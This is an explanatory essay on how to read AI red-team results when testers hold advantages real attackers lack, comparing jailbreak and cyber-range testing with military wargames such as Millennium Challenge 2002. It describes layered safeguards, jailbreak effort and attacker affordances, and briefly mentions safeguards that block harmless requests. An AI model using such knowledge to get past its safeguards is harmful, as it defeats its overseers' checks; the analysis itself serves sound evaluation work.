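# How to interpret AI red-team results when the attacker is stronger than any real one

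## Red teams and attackers stronger than real ones

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system on behalf of its owner or an outside evaluator to learn how it fails. The people or programs that attack it are the red team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to military games of the 1810s, in which the Prussian army played its own side in blue and the enemy in red, and reports that the US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. AI red teams often have advantages that no criminal would have, such as unlimited attempts, an inside view of the defence, or a model that no longer refuses anything. An overpowered adversary is a test attacker with at least one advantage that nobody expects real attackers to have.

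The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts who try to get past the safeguards of new models. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported a fortyfold difference in the expert effort required for two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Measuring the time to a jailbreak requires testers who can keep trying until they find one.

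If a red team breaks a model's safeguards after several hours, the result proves that skilled people can break them under the conditions of the test. This is a capability claim, meaning a claim that something can be done under stated conditions, so one success is enough to prove it. The claim holds even if the conditions favored the attackers, as long as whoever makes it states those conditions.

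The hours can also serve as a measure of strength, since earlier models gave way in minutes. Read like this, the exercise is a stress test, a test of whether a defence holds under a load heavier than anyone expects it to bear, and the news is rather good even though the defence gave way in the end. (The comparison does need testers of about the same skill each time. If the experts got better in between, the gain is larger than it looks.)

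The red-team experiment can't be used to forecast how often people will actually misuse the model. The need for several hours of expert work might deter nearly everyone, or nobody who matters. That depends on how many people want to try, how many have the skill, how many the company would catch, and how much the answers would help those who got through, and the experiment measured none of these. A newspaper could fairly report that experts broke a chatbot, or that chatbots have become much harder to break, but it would have no basis for reporting that criminals will break one.

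Safeguards that take several hours to break cover only a narrow range of requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Companies have put their effort into preventing biological misuse, so a model can look robust in its maker's safety report while people on Twitter are already sharing its toxic output.

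### Safeguards, jailbreaks, threat models and success rates

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model, and large companies use several together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes training that makes the model refuse, a fast classifier that flags conversations on sensitive topics, a slower reasoning model that examines the flagged conversations and blocks dangerous replies, and a process for restricting or banning accounts that show a suspicious pattern. Some of OpenAI's published jailbreak scores cover the model with only its trained refusals and others cover all the safeguards together, so the two kinds of score are easy to confuse.

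A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such measures. Some jailbreaks help an attacker much more than others. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, based on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak with the same output now rates zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

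A threat model states who attacks, what they want, what they can do and what counts as success. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a bank. If the bank worries about burglars, it gives its red team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone talking an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files instead, since lockpicks would only make the employee suspicious. For biological weapons, OpenAI similarly distinguishes between a novice who pursues a known pathogen and an expert who pursues a new one.

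The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge decides the red team achieved. It can't be interpreted without knowing the number of attempts and who or what the judge was. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the same model scores worse as *n* grows. The judge is often another AI model. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the tools that run tests use AI judges, but it found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the verdicts were.

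### Attacks on a model and attacks by a model

Evaluators also run tests in which the model is the attacker rather than the target, to find out whether it has a dangerous ability. For hacking, they usually use a cyber range, which AISI describes as a controlled, simulated network that mimics a real one. An AI agent receives a task there, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works through many steps on its own.

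When Anthropic's model Mythos Preview succeeded on one such range, AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). AISI added that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI's conclusion is about as good as a capability claim gets, because it includes the conditions under which it holds. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range that AISI had built.

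Test conditions matter just as much when the model is the attacker. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and gave it source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI workers it could direct). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it had one on the official release. It had a working attack on the kernel in less than 12 hours. The security firm Irregular tested the same model on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Either test quoted alone would give a very different impression of Astra from the other. The targets differed as well as the equipment, so we can't tell how much each contributed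 to the contrast.

A team that attacks safeguards tests the model's trained refusals, while a team that measures an ability may remove them because they hide what the model can do. Removing them is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Large-scale misuse requires both a model that can do the harmful thing and safeguards that fail to stop it, so an alarming result about one leaves open whether the other condition holds.

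### What testers get that attackers lack

An affordance is anything the attacker can use. Each common affordance removes an obstacle that would slow a real attacker down: cost, detection, lack of knowledge, or lack of skill.

| Affordance | What the tester has | Real-world obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited attempts | As many tries as the test has time for | Cost, in money and hours |
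| No bans | An account that nobody closes | Detection, since repeated tries attract attention |
| Inside knowledge | The defence's written rules or the model's hidden reasoning | Ignorance of how the defence works |
| Oracle access | A hidden filter's or grader's verdict on any input | Ignorance of why a try failed |
| Access to weights | The model's own files, on the tester's machines | Detection, since no company is watching; ignorance of the model's internals |
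| Refusals removed | A model that does not decline | Lack of skill at jailbreaking, and its cost |
| Scaffolds | Ready-made software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated tries | Lack of skill at building such software |
| Absent defenders | A target network that nobody guards | Detection, and the response to it |

Red teams usually have several of these advantages at once. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which outsiders see. Running the target model for one portion of their automated attacks took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the programs that attacked it. Four private firms had a different set of advantages, including feedback on which stage of the defences had blocked them, which is a form of oracle access. They found no jailbreak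 that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

Whether an affordance makes an attacker overpowered depends on the threat model. Access to the weights gives someone testing a closed commercial model a large advantage over a real attacker, who would have to steal the files. Every attacker has that access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says that the safeguards of such models are easy to bypass because no one controls access. Someone who tested an open-weight model only through a web interface, where they could be banned, would be weaker than a real attacker.

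### Why evaluators overpower the attacker

Evaluators have less time than attackers. Much of the red-teaming for a new model happens in the weeks before its launch, while attackers have as long as the model stays in use. Extra access partly makes up for this. According to OpenAI, testers who can see where the defence stopped them probe its weak points far more systematically than they could through the ordinary product. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public exercises and found that some evaluators under a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas might go entirely untested. Longer engagements help. OpenAI describes AISI's red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing collaboration and has not tied it to any one launch.

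No one knows who next year's attackers will be or what they will have. Abilities that start out exclusive to the leading companies' models spread to others. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 evaluations, though it cautions that this does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps. If the gap stays near that size, an attacker who looks unrealistically well equipped during the test may be ordinary before the model is retired.

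Attacks also improve after a model is released. Once somebody posts a jailbreak that took a team of specialists several weeks to develop, anyone can reuse it without repeating that work, which is why any technique that is already public gets full marks for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. The best attacker's effort can therefore matter more than the typical attacker's. Defences improve as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find, but acknowledge that companies can usually implement a fix once they know. Such a fix works for a model on the company's own servers but does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

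### The complaint about unrealistic tests

The main counterargument is that such tests alarm or reassure people about conditions nobody will meet, and it has some merit. Majumdar and colleagues observe that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Feffer and colleagues, who think that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", want organisers to ask whether the testers' resources realistically mirror the adversary's. OpenAI warns that scores on its deliberately hostile prompts do not represent performance on real traffic, but people are more likely to repeat a percentage than its caveat. Someone who sees only the headline of Kovacs's article learns that a hard test was beaten, but not whether anyone was defending the network.

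The less obvious danger is that red-team results can give false comfort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That sum would stop a casual attacker but not a state or a well-funded ransomware gang.

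An attacker in a test can also be stronger than a real one in some respects and weaker in others. In OpenAI's browser and kernel tests, Astra had 64 subagents, but the human experts supervising it could not suggest ideas, because the aim was to see what it could do alone. OpenAI notes that most research of this kind pairs the model with a person who steers it away from dead ends. A real attacker would presumably do the same. Such a test therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what people could achieve with the model, even if the model's other resources are generous.

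The complaint is correct as an objection to forecasts, but it seems weak as an objection to running the tests, since a red team with only a typical criminal's means and a few weeks to spare would miss much of what attackers find later. People can also read red-team results very differently, as happened with Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 Anthropic stated that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had red-teamed the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. A narrower jailbreak, reported by Amazon, nonetheless led to a two-week government ban. Anthropic called the jailbreak an edge case that involved only routine defensive work, according to The Decoder, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms over ordinary coding. The thousands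 of hours of testing had never ruled out a narrow jailbreak. Finding one proved that a gap existed but not how much harm would come through it, and the company and the government evidently disagreed about that.

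## What military wargames can and cannot show

Armed forces have practiced war against invented enemies for about two centuries, and the arguments about how to interpret the results closely resemble those AI evaluators now have. A wargame is a model of a conflict in which the players' decisions shape what happens. Blue still stands for the country running the game and Red for its enemy, as in the Prussian games. A control team, or white cell, umpires the game and decides each side's losses.

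In *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (1966), a US Naval War College text, Francis McHugh divided games into those that give commanders experience in making decisions and those that give them information for making decisions. He advised designers to pick one as the primary objective. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) still uses this division, but adds that a game built for one purpose will probably have some benefit for the other.

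A wargame's purpose determines how Red, the opposing side, should be played. In a game meant to give players experience, Red can be whatever enemy teaches them most. The umpire can strengthen or weaken Red partway through if the players are finding the game too easy or too hard, because nobody needs the final score. The same adjustments ruin a game meant to produce information about a plan, because the result depends on Red's capabilities, and after a few adjustments nobody can say what those were.

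An AI company could want either practice or information from red-teaming. Staff who handle security incidents need practice, and an extremely capable attacker may suit them well. Most published red-teaming aims at information, which could mean a capability claim, a stress test or a forecast. A wargame can help with the first two but is a poor source of forecasts. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, also explains that designers simplify whatever matters less to the sponsor's question. A game about how staff officers make decisions may therefore model missiles too crudely to teach anyone much about them.

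### Plausible and probable

The UK Ministry of Defence wants its officers to play more wargames, which makes its list of four limits more persuasive. Wargames are not reproducible, because players make different choices from the same starting position and most games involve chance. They are qualitative. The combat rules may produce numbers, but these vary between plays, so a sponsor who needs a figure probably needs another method. Wargames are also not predictive. Finally, they are only as good as their participants. An overconfident team can do harm, and a group of officers with similar careers may miss what an outsider would see.

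The ministry says a game can illustrate that something is plausible but can't establish that it is probable. To get a probability from a game, you would have to know how often the real enemy would choose Red's moves, and a single game contains only one set of choices, made by people who are not the enemy. Playing again with other players, scenarios or starting conditions allows firmer conclusions because it shows which results depend on one person's cleverness, but it doesn't show which of those players the enemy most resembles.

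One rule in Anderson and Dilegge's *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) is never to claim that a single wargame has validated anything. They argue that games identify problems and that a series of games may thoroughly discredit a bad idea, but they would not use the word "validation" until the war is won. They point out that the Germans kept wargaming the methods later known as blitzkrieg even after these had worked in Poland, and overhauled their plan for invading France as a result.

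### Likely enemies and dangerous ones

A wargame's controllers set Red's strength. The UK Ministry of Defence tells them that they may vary the level of threat, so they can increase it to see where a plan fails, much as bank regulators test balance sheets against a recession worse than the one they expect. The result shows how much threat the plan withstood. The game provides no evidence of how strong the real enemy is, which is a question for intelligence officers.

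US military planning doctrine deals with the problem by having staffs play each candidate plan against at least two enemy courses of action, the most likely and the most dangerous. If a plan works against the likely enemy and fails against the dangerous one, the commander may well adopt it and hold a reserve in case the worst happens. If it fails against the likely enemy, the staff needs a new plan. The two results lead to different decisions, so it would be a mistake to blend them into one score. (It would also require knowing how probable the dangerous course is, which is usually the thing nobody knows.)

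Even an enemy's most dangerous course of action is one the enemy can carry out, but an overpowered adversary can do things the real enemy can't. For example, a red team that can read a company's confidential safeguard policies has an advantage that even the most dangerous criminal lacks, unless criminals can get those policies too. Its results therefore need a separate label, and a famous military example shows what happens when people dispute the label.

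### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials and calls the exercise the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history. Congress ordered the exercise, which took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some at 17 simulation sites and others at nine training grounds with real troops, ships and aircraft. Most of the later trouble came from mixing real and simulated forces.

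U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to assess a theory called rapid decisive operations, in which superior information allows US forces to defeat a regional enemy quickly. The supporting ideas in its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* included operational net assessment, an intelligence process that treats the enemy as a system of connected parts, and effects-based operations, which combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure to produce a particular effect. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) gave the official rationale before the exercise, which was that combat is the wrong place to discover that a theory of warfare doesn't work.

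The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007, and most people took Red for Iraq or Iran. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a Red team of 90. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally chosen Van Riper because he thought him devious. Kernan promised beforehand that the game would be free play and that Red could win. According to Slate, anything goes in free play, whereas a scripted game requires both sides to perform certain moves.

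Blue began with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he decided to attack first. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes a rehearsal on 26 July with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use. Blue did not react. When Red struck, it fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks. The salvo overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Van Riper estimated that it took five or ten minutes.

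Kernan had real troops in North Carolina and California waiting to carry out a landing and a parachute drop, and their transport aircraft were free for only 36 hours. The landing needed a fleet, so he told the control team to refloat the ships, and the game went on. The control team recorded that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says the team worked backwards to that result from the minimum that Blue needed in order to continue. The same strike therefore sank 19 ships or four, depending on who judged it. Published attack success rates for AI models can differ for the same reason.

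Accounts differ on how often the control team restored Blue's fleet. Anderson, who was on the Red team, and Dilegge write that it did so several times, each time removing some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could compete with Red. Zenko describes one restoration. He defends it in Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, saying that the command had a very complex game to run and that the live training could not realistically have continued otherwise.

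The restrictions on Red damaged the results more than the refloating did, although the refloating attracted most of the ridicule. Some of the restrictions were in place before the strike. Van Riper, Zenko and Kernan between them describe the following artificial conditions, which did not all favour the same side.

| Artificial condition | Side it helped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's ships sat close to the shore | Red | Real ships had to keep to training lanes, and the simulated ones copied their positions |
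| Some of the ships' self-defence systems were off | Red | In the simulation they fired at civilian traffic |
| Blue had weapons not due until after 2007, such as an airborne laser | Blue | The exercise was about future forces |
| Red could not attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue | Blue could not revise its orders in that interval |
| Red could not start major attacks at night | Blue | Too few staff to run the simulation around the clock |
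| Red could not use chemical weapons | Blue | No time to wait for contamination to clear; out of character for Red's commander |
| Red could not fire on Blue's transport aircraft and had to expose its air defences | Blue | The live landings had to go ahead on time |

From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. The control team then scripted much of the war. When Blue lacked the numbers to take four islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two. When Blue's sensors could not find Red's commander, the controllers gave Blue his location each day until his death, which they had scheduled for 9 August.

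### Whether the exercise validated anything

Senior officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, and the military communications association AFCEA repeated that it had "tested and validated" them. The claim mattered because General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the experiment to affect doctrine, training and organisation more than anything the department had done before, according to Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002).

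Blue's victory is no evidence that its methods work, because Red could not win after 29 July. The command acknowledged in its own report, which took about ten years to reach the public, that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". Even without a script, this would have been only one game, and a plan that beats one Red commander might lose to another.

The command had done something similar in a smaller exercise a year earlier. Zenko reports that the control team told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its concepts.

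Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors of the relevant types in the 2002 wargame than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He advised drawing no conclusions from Blue's success at shooting down ballistic missiles. People tend to check a test's realism only when they dislike the result, but giving the defender unrealistically good equipment can produce a worthless pass as easily as giving it to the attacker can produce a worrying failure.

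Kernan had become more careful by 17 September. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing with the experiment's designer, Major General Dean Cash, he put forward only two of the four main concepts as ready for the next stage. He said effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and operational net assessment lacked supporting tools. He also regretted having used the phrase "free play".

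Some of the results were valid despite the scripting. Bell stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders while he flew across the country, and lost communications for only about 15 minutes as he moved from the aircraft to a ship. Kernan wanted to buy the system immediately. The exercise was sound evidence that the system could do this, because the link had to work over real distances whatever Red's orders were. It would take a different test to show how well the system would work while an enemy tried to jam it.

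### Whether Red was realistic

Kernan defended the exercise by arguing that Red's victory depended on conditions no admiral would accept. The Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon, but the live ships had to avoid commercial shipping and ended up in plain view of the shore. The simulation copied their positions, and nobody noticed until Red attacked. Kernan also complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which implies that Red had inside knowledge of the timetable.

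That last complaint is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. In the same briefing, Kernan said that Van Riper had not wanted extra information and did not know about some of the scheduling constraints. Van Riper reports that technicians had removed every connection to Blue's data from his computer, and that filters removed Blue's true positions from the screens he used. An experienced officer could presumably guess a good deal about when a landing was due, but a real opponent would guess well too.

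Red's methods had real precedents. Van Riper used couriers for sensitive messages and signal lights to launch aircraft, so that Blue would have no radio traffic to intercept. A 2002 assessment from the U.S. Naval Institute, written from leaks, notes that the Taliban switched to motorcycle messengers in Afghanistan after realising their radios were insecure. It also describes how Red's boats made their movements look routine before attacking, and compares this with the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which began under cover of an exercise. The assessment finds the execution less plausible, because Red's boats would have needed to hit all the main ships at nearly the same moment, and a force that communicates by courier reacts slowly once its first plan is over.

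Cash and Van Riper also disagreed about whether Red would have used chemical weapons. Cash said at the September briefing that using them made no sense for the character his team had created for Red's commander. Van Riper had already written in his report of 12 August that the profile he worked from clearly included a readiness to use them if Blue invaded the mainland. Nobody seems to have settled before the exercise what Red's commander was like, so afterwards each side could choose the version that suited it. An AI evaluator with a vague threat model has the same problem. Once an attack has worked, it is too late to discuss impartially whether real attackers would have tried it.

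### Two ways to misread a loss

Part of the result holds even if the Navy is right that it never fights this way. Cash could see both sides during the game and knew that Red was about to strike. He was puzzled that Blue's staff had no idea, since operational net assessment was supposed to tell them and Bell himself had sensed something. An intelligence summary of 15 July had even described Red's air training as consistent with a coordinated missile strike on a valuable US ship. The staff's failure to anticipate the attack doesn't depend on how far the ships were from shore or whether their guns were switched on, so moving the fleet over the horizon might have saved the carrier but wouldn't have fixed the intelligence process.

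So it helps to ask which parts of a loss depend on the unrealistic condition. Van Riper's report contains one good attempt to do this. After the strike, analysts found that a flaw in the simulation had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched weapons. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare recounted the damage without any air-launched hits, which is more generous to Blue than fixing the flaw would have been. Only one more cruiser survived, so the flaw was real but hardly affected the result. Van Riper made no similar recount for the ships' position, which may have mattered a great deal, so more than twenty years later we still don't know how much of the fleet's loss depended on it.

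The standard warning against dismissing a wargame loss comes from the Japanese navy's rehearsal of its plan for the Battle of Midway. The team playing the Americans sank several Japanese carriers, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had written the plan. The Americans then sank the carriers in the real battle in June 1942. We should be careful with this example, because people rarely retell the cases where a cancelled sinking never came true. How much a loss should worry a commander depends on how much more likely it is under a bad plan than under a good one (the likelihood ratio), and a single case can't establish that.

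Treating the loss as a forecast is the opposite error. Jones writes that the defeat foreshadowed the challenges the United States met in Iraq in 2003. This is loosely true, because low-tech opponents caused great difficulty there, but no one sank an American carrier, and the invasion itself succeeded within weeks.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provided a closer comparison. In June, James Jackson reported in the Center for International Maritime Security's *Iran War Series* (2026) that American ships had a near-perfect record of intercepting Iranian cruise missiles, drones and swarms of small boats. Someone who had read the 2002 strike as a prediction would have expected Iran to sink many of those ships. Yet Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and three months later the strait was still closed and most of Iran's mobile missiles, drones and fast boats were intact.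 In July, Viscovich (2026) judged in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms* that Iran held the strategic advantage despite American tactical successes.

The war tested different conditions from the game, so it did not refute the game's result. Van Riper's strike was evidence about a surprised fleet, close to shore, with some of its defences off. None of those conditions held in the war, where the ships also had 24 more years of improvements and their crews expected to be shot at. The war does undermine the habit of remembering that small boats beat the US Navy in the game while forgetting the conditions.

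### Training against an enemy that is too good

An excessively strong Red may be an advantage in a game meant to give experience. The US Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, keeps a resident opposing force that fights one visiting unit after another on ground it knows intimately, and usually wins. Cash, who had commanded the centre, said that the young soldiers in that force are free to act as they like, but that their commander is a "condition set". The trainers decide what he does, and so how strong a threat the visitors face, according to what the visitors need to practise.

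The Gulf War of 1991 is the usual, though weak, evidence that training against a tough practice enemy works. American armoured units, many of them trained at Fort Irwin, defeated Iraqi divisions in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. Officers have often credited the training, and some said the Iraqis were easier opponents than the practice enemy at Fort Irwin. But the Americans also had better tanks and sights, and the Iraqis had been under air attack for more than five weeks. To isolate the effect of the training, we would have to compare units that had trained at Fort Irwin with similar units that had not, facing similar resistance.

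The Gulf War gives much clearer evidence that wargame results can be poor forecasts. A planner who took the visiting units' record at Fort Irwin as a prediction would have expected the US Army to lose to Iraq. As far as anyone knows, nobody did, because everyone understood that the opposing force was there to teach. When people repeat AI red-team results without their conditions, readers lack that understanding and may take the results as predictions.

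Players can also learn from a wargame whose results are unreliable. Bell lost his fleet in the first week, called it "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson", and by his own estimate went on to set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. The refloated ships and scripted surrenders did not undo that lesson. The UK Ministry of Defence cites an Israeli view that trainees have to fail and be surprised to learn, but it also warns that a game that exaggerates an event's consequences can teach false lessons. Officers who spend years losing to an enemy with perfect knowledge of the terrain might become too cautious against an ordinary one. A company that trains its staff only against superhuman attackers could make the same mistake, for example by blocking so many harmless requests that customers leave.

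### Games that got it right

Players in some wargames did anticipate what happened, which complicates the rule that wargames don't predict. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed German submarine attacks on Atlantic convoys from 1942 to 1945. Players acting as escort commanders viewed the board through a screen that showed only what they would have known in a real battle, with the submarines' tracks hidden. The unit used its first games to examine how a submarine might best approach a convoy at night, and correctly theorized from them that submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. According to the ministry, the unit also foresaw acoustic torpedoes.

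The unit had an advantage that most AI evaluators lack. The attacks it was trying to explain were already happening, so it could test the theory its games suggested against reports from the ships and discard the theory if the two disagreed.

In 1905, Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. The ministry credits the game with prompting the changes that put the British army in the right place in 1914. The result was more precise than a wargame is supposed to give, mostly because it came from counting ships, which has little to do with guessing what an enemy will choose. A game can be quite reliable about bottlenecks on the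 players' own side, and the same is probably true of AI tests that reveal a slow review queue or a filter that nobody monitors.

Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Naval War College after the Second World War that its students had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing surprised the navy except the kamikaze attacks near the end. His remark is evidence that many varied games can cover most of what an enemy might do, but not that the games predicted which of those things would happen. If students play a war in hundreds of versions, nearly every real event will have appeared in one of them, along with a great many that never occurred. The kamikaze was a tactic that American officers would not have chosen themselves, so more games by the same kind of player might never have produced it.

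All these successes come from a handbook that promotes wargaming, so they are a selected sample. Nobody has counted the games that anticipated nothing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI evaluators can repeat an automated attack on a language model many times, so the limits that wargames face on reproducibility and sample size don't apply. Kernan said he would have preferred to do most such military experiments in simulation, where you can stop, reset and run them again until you have the data. If an attack program succeeds in 30 of 1,000 independent runs, its observed success rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 4 percent. If the rate stays the same over 10,000 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 2.7 to 3.3 percent.

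The limit on prediction still applies to automated red-teaming. More runs narrow the range of estimated success rates, but only for one program attacking one version of the model, with a given number of attempts and a given judge. Even a million more runs wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about whether a person could succeed with a trick that the program doesn't contain. In wargaming terms, the evaluator has played the same Red over and over. The added precision may make people more confident about real attackers, even though it applies only to the artificial one.

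Some AI red-teaming can't be repeated, either. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes wargames, which are flexible but hard to repeat, from computer models, which cost more to set up but allow quick variations. Automated attacks are like the computer models. A team of human experts who spend several weeks looking for a jailbreak is much closer to a wargame, because the experts remember what they learned and the company fixes what they found, so nobody can repeat the exercise under the same conditions. All four of the ministry's limits apply to such a team's result, even if it appears in a safety report next to a table of percentages.

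Testing a chatbot can avoid one problem with military wargames. Much of the dispute over Millennium Challenge was about whether simulated ships behaved like real ones, but people who attack a chatbot are attacking the real system, provided that they test the version and safeguards that customers get. Realism becomes a problem again when a model attacks a simulated network. A cyber range may have no active defenders, for example, which makes it similar to a fleet with its guns switched off.

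AI attacks are also easier to repeat, so evaluators can test a complaint about realism. The control team in 2002 had one fleet, one Red commander and a 36-hour window, so it couldn't replay the strike with the ships over the horizon. An AI evaluator can often remove one of the attacker's advantages, run the attack again and measure how far the success rate falls. If the rate hardly changes, the advantage mattered as little as the missile flaw that cost Blue one cruiser. If it falls to almost nothing, the result applies only to attackers who have that advantage, and someone still has to find out whether any exist.

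## Recording what the attacker was given

An evaluator can remove one of the attacker's advantages and rerun the attack only if someone recorded what the advantages were. It is best to record them before the first attack, to avoid the kind of argument the organisers of Millennium Challenge had afterwards.

An affordance record lists everything the testers can use, with four entries for each item: how much the testers receive, how much a named real attacker would have, the evidence for the attacker's amount, and which way the difference shifts the result. The attacker has to be specific enough that the evaluator could be wrong about them, such as "a ransomware gang that rents its tools." "Malicious actors" is too broad, because almost any resource is available to some malicious actor somewhere.

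### A record for an invented test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot's safeguards stop fraudsters from using it to write scam messages. It is worried about a crew of three who run romance and investment scams and buy accounts in bulk. It gives four professional testers one working week and 60 goals, each a particular kind of message to get from the chatbot. Everything in the table, including the evidence, is made up.

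| Affordance | Testers | Fraud crew | Evidence about the crew | Effect on the testers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 per goal, no bans | About 12 per account before a ban; a new account costs $5 | Logs of 310 accounts banned for fraud; prices on two criminal markets | Raises it |
| Time | 160 hours in one week | Months | Logs linking some accounts to one crew over seven months | Lowers it |
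| Inside knowledge | The written safeguard policy | None | No leaked copy on the criminal forums searched | Raises it |
| Feedback | Which safeguard blocked each attempt | Only the refusal | What an ordinary customer sees | Raises it |
| Skill | Professional red-teamers | Copies public jailbreaks | Transcripts from the banned accounts | Raises it |
| Languages | English | English and three others | The same transcripts | Probably lowers it |
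| Other AI models | None | Perhaps an open-weight model to help write attacks | None; the company is guessing | Lowers it, if the guess is right |
| Instructions | A two-page brief with three example scams | None; the crew tries whatever pays | The same transcripts | Unknown |

Real attackers can cheaply match the testers' freedom from bans, even though it looks like the testers' most artificial advantage. At 12 attempts per account, 200 attempts take 17 accounts, which cost the crew $85. Anyone who expects to earn more than that from the message can match the testers, unless the company can link the accounts and close them together. The second figure should therefore be what the attacker could get at a price they would pay, which may be much more than they have used so far.

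The logs are also biased, because they contain only the people the company caught. Crews that never set off a filter are probably more skilled than the ones in the logs.

Four of the differences raise the testers' success rate and three lower it, but the record doesn't show how large each effect is, so we can't conclude that the test exaggerates the danger on balance. The company also can't call the result a worst case, because the real crew has more time and more languages.

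### Success criteria, goals and conditions

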